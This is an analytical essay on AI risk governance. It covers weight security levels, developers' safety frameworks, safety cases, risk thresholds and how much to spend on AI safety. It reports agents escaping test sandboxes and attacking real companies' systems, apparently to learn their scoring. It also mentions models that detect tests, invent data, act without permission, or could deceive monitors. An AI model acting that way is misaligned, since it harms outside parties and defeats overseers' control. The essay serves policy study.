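A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Someone who steals them can run the model on other computers and remove its safeguards, so a company's promises about how it will release the model no longer help. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research organisation RAND, proposes five security levels for weights. Much like the design basis threat for a reactor, each level describes the attackers a developer should be able to stop.

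| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by the leading cyber powers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers |

Anthropic names a RAND level as a goal for the whole industry, which is not a claim to have reached it. It thinks developers will probably need security "roughly in line with" SL4 once models can replace scarce experts in creating new weapons, or can automate AI research. For models that help with known weapons, it recommends precautions against opportunistic theft. That is a much weaker standard, and it isn't designed to stop a state that sets out to steal a particular model.

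Even SL4 would not stop a leading state that made the theft a top priority. Anthropic has started what it calls "moonshot" research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to provide such security affordably. If a credible safety regime bound all the leading developers, Anthropic would also choose not to defend against some strong attackers, because the developers would not have to treat one another as threats.

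OpenAI instead describes its security by citing outside audits and international standards such as ISO 27001. These are useful evidence that a company manages security in an orderly way, but a reader can't tell from them which attackers it could stop.

States might also try to jailbreak a model instead of stealing it. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it might face attackers more sophisticated than its tests could simulate. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, by October it had built an automated system that found more jailbreaks in its biological weapons classifiers than the few hundred volunteers in its reward programme had. The company hopes such methods will keep it ahead of state-sponsored teams, but this result does not show that they can.

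### The pledge to pause

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that does not contain this commitment.

Anthropic reasoned that one developer can't make the world safe alone. If a careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

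It now promises to delay in only two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then delay until it had contained the risk or lost its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It would then delay until its own safeguards were as good as theirs. It can still choose to delay at other times.

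Whether it helps for one developer to pause alone depends on how dangerous its own models are. Suppose three careless developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year and a careful one has a 0.1% chance, for a total risk of about 3.1%. If the careful developer pauses and its customers move to the others, the risk from each of the others might rise to 1.05%, which brings the total to 3.15%. But if the fourth developer's models are as dangerous as the rest, its pause cuts the total from 4% to 3.15%. Anthropic's old pledge to pause applied only when its safeguards were inadequate, so the second example is often closer to the situation in which it would have had to pause.

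The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the lost pledge in a list of criticisms of Anthropic, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, replied with a list of choices that had cost it money or slowed it down, including strict filtering of biological questions and the delay of a model called Mythos. These choices are evidence of good intentions, but they are a poor substitute for a commitment because outsiders can't know in advance which sacrifices the company will make next time.

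### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents (models that can use software tools to carry out tasks) in an environment meant to be isolated. The agents broke out and attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently to learn how the test would score them.

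Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* mentions that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models reached the internet and entered real companies' systems without permission. The incidents also happened during security tests.

Both companies had relied on isolation to make the tests safe. But a model that is good at hacking is also good at breaking out, so containment is most likely to fail when the model being tested is dangerous. OpenAI had warned in its 2025 framework that a model able to hack and to act alone for long periods might bypass the sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and monitoring meant to constrain it. That could compromise the company's ability to control every other risk.

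Anthropic first told Congress that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". According to Calvin's list, it later retreated from that description. A better checklist can fix a badly configured test, but a model prone to attacking strangers may do so again through the next gap. Both explanations could be true. Engineers will eventually misconfigure something, so a safe test needs another layer of protection that still works when they do.

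OpenAI has since changed its approach. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company should not rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal use that involves tools. To test the containment against the kind of attacker it has to stop, the company also has teams of its strongest models try to escape.

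The new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A developer that uses it has less computing power left for training and customers than a rival that doesn't. Anthropic cited this competitive pressure when it dropped its pledge.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had already loosened its limit on releases once, in April 2025. Until then, it had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", Fortune (2025) reports. The new framework lets it release a model with High capabilities if the safeguards are good enough. Some experts welcomed the clearer categories, while others had concerns about the change.

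In August 2026, a new OpenAI model called GPT-6 Astra came close to the framework's Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused some of its training and began rewriting the framework. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had become its first model to reach Critical. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers. Only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

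Under the 2025 framework, a Critical rating can delay a model's release without preventing it, because the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that it considers good enough.

One argument for limited access is that trusted defenders can use the model to find and repair flaws before criminals have anything similar, which they could not do if OpenAI withheld it entirely. But limiting who may use the model does not stop a thief from copying it or the model from breaking out of a test, so the decision also depends on OpenAI's security and monitoring.

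OpenAI did hold back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* said that the company had cancelled the planned October release after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in its November post that it was holding the model back and said it does so when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had also proposed requiring developers to document the safety of a training run before continuing it.

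### Anthropic reaches its research threshold

Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI to double the pace of AI progress in a way that seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling is a demanding standard, because if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. At that rate, the old sixfold margin would last only about five months.

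In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found in a related study that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This estimate is rough. Mowshowitz gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the lower end would not meet the threshold.

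Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time. It told investors on 2 November that it might soon meet the threshold, and on 10 November that it had, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold by itself.

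Acting on a forecast is sensible, because a company that recognises a threshold only after crossing it has had no warning. The review also shows what outsiders can contribute when a company lets them see its data. Anthropic could still redact what METR published, and one of Anthropic's founders acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot, partly to avoid showing rivals how to go faster. Readers therefore have to take some of METR's conclusions on trust.

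For models at this level, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing them. The argument should also cover malicious employees, including the chief executive. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard alone. It plans to log and analyse all its important development work, continue its security research, test its models and safeguards more thoroughly, and publish the results with outside review. The company has therefore said publicly that its models are reaching a level that calls for protection it can't guarantee.

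Anthropic has also slowed down voluntarily. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using new frontier models to help improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He recommended that the industry wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, and said the extra time had helped it fix more than 18,000 security issues. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

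Suppose a developer needs 90 days to build each model with the help of the previous one and makes little progress while it waits. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle to 104 days, which slows the pace only slightly. If AI later cuts the building time to 10 days, the same wait lengthens the cycle to 24 days and more than halves the pace. The rule therefore slows development most when development is fastest, though the effect is smaller if the older model can keep working during the wait.

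*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. Amodei thinks developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by Mowshowitz, replies that Amodei asserts this last claim without arguing for it. If even the best current practice is "woefully inadequate", as Mowshowitz believes, encouraging rivals to copy it while racing against them is a bad strategy.

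### What the law requires

Developers can follow the European Union's code of practice to show that they comply with its AI Act. The passage METR quotes requires them to define measurable levels of risk for each severe danger, based on what models can do. At least one level must be higher than the developer's model has reached. The developer decides where to set the levels.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe their thresholds for identifying models that could cause a catastrophe, but again the developers choose the thresholds. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. GovAI notes that the companies' own policies were a foundation for these laws.

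A law that holds companies to their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic keeps its legal commitments in a separate document from its main policy. Calvin complains that this document is weaker than the policy and sets no binding rules for how the company uses its models internally, which is where Anthropic expects the danger of sabotage to appear first.

Federal rules are still mostly voluntary. In September, six technology companies signed a legally unenforceable White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei's November essay proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators working inside the companies. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and give governments a role in helping set the pace of frontier AI development.

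The laws do contain numbers for the size of a harm, but neither the California provision nor the European one that METR quotes sets a maximum probability. To comply with the laws, OpenAI counts any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. That is a far lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in its own Preparedness Framework. The limit that Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed for industrial accidents also starts at 50 deaths, but it caps how likely such accidents may be. OpenAI undertakes to keep the risk within "acceptable levels", and decides for itself what is acceptable.

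## Does the comparison between AI and engineered defences hold?

The comparison with dykes and reactors holds well for the people who choose the protection, because AI developers have many of the same incentives as TEPCO and Chubu. It holds less well for the hazard, because AI systems, unlike floods, become more capable every few months and can look for ways around their safeguards.

### Similar incentives

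An AI catastrophe might be very unlikely in any one year and still do enormous damage. By van Dantzig's reasoning, that can justify a lot of protection if the protection lowers the risk at a reasonable price.

Most of the loss would fall on people outside the company. The economist Charles Jones (2025) writes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that AI labs' decisions have "huge externalities", effects on others that the labs have little reason to consider. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, likewise concludes that companies lack the commercial incentives to manage risks to the whole country. Like the owner of the chemical plant, an AI developer is therefore likely to spend too little on protection. Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips and use the money for safety research.

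Developers also supply most of the measurements of their own models. On 1 December 2026, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* reported that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes an agreed capability limit. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has published its own perplexity values, but outsiders can't verify them. Its chief scientist concedes that the measure is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. The values may well be honest, but outsiders couldn't tell if they weren't, just as the regulator at Hamaoka couldn't tell from Chubu's 20 waves that anything was wrong. Outsiders should have less confidence in such numbers until someone independent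 can run the tests.

Commercial pressure affects the standards as well as the measurements. Anthropic cited its competitors when it dropped its pledge to pause, and American reactor owners have long argued that safety rules cost too much. But the NRC, which sets the reactor rules, doesn't sell electricity, while an AI company gains from relaxing its own policy. The remedy is to have someone outside the company assess the danger before the company considers the cost.

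### A different kind of hazard

Wemelsfelder could count high waters at Hook of Holland, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to count. A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk is low, because even if the chance of one were 50% a year, three years would pass without one 12.5% of the time.

Smaller incidents might help analysts estimate the risk of a catastrophe, as ordinary storms did for the Dutch. In September 2026 OpenAI published six reports of models that had, for example, invented data or acted without permission. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, the company said the reports did not indicate how often this happens. To work that out, analysts would also need to know how many times the models had behaved properly. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, an article in a scientific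 policy forum, describes the evidence on AI-enabled attacks and loss of control as partial, which is why experts make very different predictions. The lack of a record is a reason to distrust both alarming and reassuring probabilities, but it does not show that the true risk is high.

AI also changes faster than most standards are revised. If a dangerous ability doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold in a year and 512-fold in three years, so a review every ten years, like the one planned for American rainfall estimates, would come too late. Developers need reviews that begin when a model reaches a certain ability, whatever the date. But a company that runs a model on its own computers can also add a safeguard within days, while a reactor owner may need years to move a generator.

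An attacker can search a defence for its weakest point, which a storm hitting a dyke cannot do. Suppose a safeguard has 100 places, each with a 1% chance of having a gap. An accident that tests one place at random gets through 1% of the time, but an attacker who can try all 100 has a 63% chance of finding at least one gap. The design basis threat for a reactor is a closer comparison for AI than the design level of a dyke, because it deals with people who adapt.

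Even that comparison is incomplete, because an AI model may detect that it is being tested. A good result is then weaker evidence of how the model will behave in ordinary use. Developers need testers who keep looking for new attacks, and protection that still works if the model behaves differently outside the test.

Nobody knows of a physical maximum for what AI could do, but the National Academies found no convincing upper limit for rainfall either. A more important difference from rainfall is that developers can decide not to build a model above a certain ability. Altman and Brockman propose limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Society could raise these limits as safety techniques improve, but the proposal leaves open who would enforce them.

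A broken dyke floods only the land behind it, but an AI model can run in thousands of places at once, and every copy has the same flaws. Once someone publishes the model's weights, nobody can recall them. Dangerous abilities also spread without theft. Sytsma explains in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026) that once a developer has demonstrated an ability, others can reproduce it more cheaply as hardware and methods improve. If the cost halves every year, an ability that costs $1 billion today will cost about $1 million in ten years.

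The safeguards on the first such model therefore mainly give governments time to prepare vaccines or repair software. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" in complex technology to argue that countries prepared for repeated AI accidents could end up better off than those that won the initial race to build AI. This argument supports a different kind of protection, aimed at recovery, which works only if enough people and institutions survive.

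A worldwide, permanent loss would leave nobody to send help or learn from the disaster. The floods at New Orleans, Blayais and Fukushima all led to better defences, but people can't rely on learning from a catastrophe that happens only once. The possibility of such a loss is the strongest reason in the comparison for buying more protection before the evidence is complete.

### From tolerable risk to capability thresholds

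American building codes base the amount of shaking a building must withstand on a tolerable chance of collapse. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose a similar approach for AI. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability of a given harm. For example, a company might decide that its model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

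American aviation already has such a limit. Failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. At a summit in South Korea in 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but could define them by a model's abilities instead of probabilities. Koessler and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether capability thresholds keep the risk acceptable.

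They want companies to choose the tolerable risk first and then map the ways a model could lead to the harm. Analysts use this map to estimate which abilities would push the risk over the limit and which safeguards would bring it back down. Those abilities become the capability thresholds. For everyday decisions, the company can then rely mostly on tests of what its model can do, because abilities are easier to measure than risks.

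Suppose that 200 people a year would use a model to try to make a biological weapon, and that society tolerates one extra successful attack in 500 years. A model that gives each of them a 1 in 100,000 chance of success just meets the limit without safeguards:

200 × 1/100,000 = 1/500 per year

If 200 people would try to cause a catastrophe, the capability threshold belongs where each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding. If a later model raises that chance to 1 in 1,000, safeguards must stop 99% of the attempts. But if 2,000 people would try, the threshold should be ten times lower, and analysts may have little idea how many would.

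For that reason, Koessler and colleagues say risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. If thresholds determined decisions, companies could produce artificially low risk estimates to stay under the limit. But setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to find out how much reducing a risk would cost and then decide that the risk is acceptable. It also helps a company divide its safety budget consistently between different dangers.

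Someone still has to choose the limit, which means deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to make this choice. Companies can start experimenting in the meantime.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the method in 1965, and industries such as aerospace later adopted it. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues (2024) proposed that AI developers use safety cases to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release.

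A developer might claim, for instance, that members of the public can't use its model to make a biological weapon. The developer would break this into smaller claims, such as that the model lacks certain knowledge or that a filter blocks dangerous questions. It would give evidence for each claim and explain why the evidence supports it. The claim about missing knowledge may not hold for a better model, so the developer has to revise the case as the model changes.

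Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method behind it. Their main complaint is that AI safety cases tend to concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to release, while engineers in other industries begin the case with the design and keep revising it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not merely because the test flights didn't crash. For an AI model, those decisions might include what to leave out of the training data.

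Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in the arguments themselves. In one example, researchers claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, then present evidence without explaining how it establishes the claim. This can lead to what engineers call "paper safety", where people use a document to approve a decision they have already made.

A related objection comes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who worries that safety cases are bad for people's reasoning and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. The worry is reasonable, because someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves gathering evidence about risks throughout development. That answers the objection only if the people gathering the evidence can report bad news and stop the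 work.

Their critique also weakens a common argument for safety cases, that they have worked in other dangerous industries. If AI developers leave out the practices that made safety cases work there, the record of those industries is little evidence that the method will work for AI.

OpenAI's September 2026 call for safety cases partly addresses the complaint about timing, because it covers reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

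The guidelines contain practical measures too. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, developers should:

- avoid rewarding a model for cheating
- track whether it recognises tests
- keep records of its actions that nobody can alter

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review each case and any one of them should be able to veto the training run. The managers' performance reviews should take safety into account. If nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert, the run should pause automatically.

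A veto gives the safety case practical force, but all the managers in that process work for the developer. The guidelines also don't cover later use of the model, inside or outside the company. In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing its releases. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully carried them out, but he isn't sure they would be enough.

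No regulator has to approve these cases before a run continues. OpenAI has also proposed international safety standards, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that the company does not intend them for licensing or approving models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. The body could compare the companies' safety cases if they agreed to share them.

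### How much would be worth spending?

Jones compares the risk from AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large as that mortality rate. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that he cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

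American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP per person. This is an upper limit, because it assumes the money would remove the whole risk.

Jones's model allows for spending that removes only part of it. People divide their income between consumption and safety, and then face a single risk of extinction at the end of a period. If they spend *x*, the risk is

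*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀ exp(−*αx*)

where *δ*₀ is the risk without any spending, *φ* the share that money can remove, and *α* the effectiveness of the spending. The best *x* is the point where another dollar of safety is worth as much as another dollar of consumption.

In the baseline case, the risk is 1% and the period lasts ten years. Spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk, and no amount of spending could remove more than half. Jones gives no value to future generations and doesn't count AI's benefits. The table shows the optimal yearly spending he calculates when he changes one assumption at a time.

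| Assumption | Best spending (% of GDP) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| Life worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3 |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5 |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random inputs, including risks between 0 and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

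These results look too high, even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs each person about $88,000, using his figure of $56,000 for yearly consumption. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The likely cause is a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version. The formula appears to measure spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in multiples of one year's income, which makes safety look ten times too valuable.

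With matching units and the other baseline assumptions unchanged, spending isn't worthwhile until the risk reaches about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the best level of spending is about 8% of GDP. The model can still support very large spending, but only for someone who thinks the risk is closer to the researchers' median estimate, or who gives weight to future generations. It does not support Jones's claim, quoted by Stanford GSB (2026), that people should take "economically large" action even if the probability is 1%.

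Jones's inputs are mostly guesses. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, the economist Danial Lashkari notes the "huge uncertainty" about them but praises Jones for working on an important problem despite the lack of data.

Another approach is to start from the cost and ask what must be true for the benefits to justify it. RAND took this approach in an October 2025 report on preventing, mitigating or responding to AI risks. Mueller and Stewart used the same logic for American security spending.

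Suppose a programme costs $20 billion a year and would prevent a tenth of all AI catastrophes, each costing $10 trillion. It breaks even if the yearly chance of a catastrophe is

20 billion / (0.1 × 10 trillion) = 2%

If the programme would prevent half of them, a chance of 0.4% is enough. People can use this calculation to see what they would have to believe to support the programme, though not to find the true probability. They may also find that they disagree about whether the programme works rather than about how dangerous AI is.

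Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, including AI disasters, without any appeal to the distant future. They think an argument based on all future people goes too far, since it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, and that democratic governments could not adopt it as policy.

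### False confidence and lost benefits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, thinks company safety frameworks imply more confidence than anyone can justify. A policy that matches each threshold with safeguards suggests that the developer knows where the danger begins and what would contain it. Anthropic's abandoned sixfold margin supports this criticism. However, companies admit much of this uncertainty, and an uncertain threshold is still more useful than none if people treat it as a warning. The criticism is strongest when a company uses its framework as a reason to continue.

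The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, objects that the industry is emptying safety-engineering terms of their meaning. OpenAI uses "defence in depth" for its combination of alignment, monitoring and other protections, but engineers would also ask whether the layers fail independently. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitoring works better when a model's written reasoning reveals its intentions. A deceptive model might therefore defeat alignment and monitoring together. The term is still useful if the company also reports how often the layers fail at the same time.

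Other critics think too much caution is the greater danger. CNAS warns the United States against basing policies only on "speculative fears", but also against leaving AI unregulated. Strict standards could delay new medicines and economic growth. In an earlier paper, Jones considered AI that raises growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. He found that people might accept a fairly large risk if AI also helped them live longer.

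If advanced AI would save a million lives a year, delaying it by a year would lead to a million deaths it could have prevented. In a world of 8 billion people, the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than 1 in 8,000. If AI would save ten million lives a year, the delay would have to lower that chance by more than 1 in 800. The delay might not lower the chance at all if a less careful developer took the lead in the meantime.

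The forecast of a million lives saved is also speculative, so weak evidence doesn't justify counting the benefits while ignoring the risks. Some precautions, such as keeping unalterable records and letting outsiders check test results, would delay the benefits very little, and far less than stopping development for a year. They would also produce some of the evidence that both sides lack.
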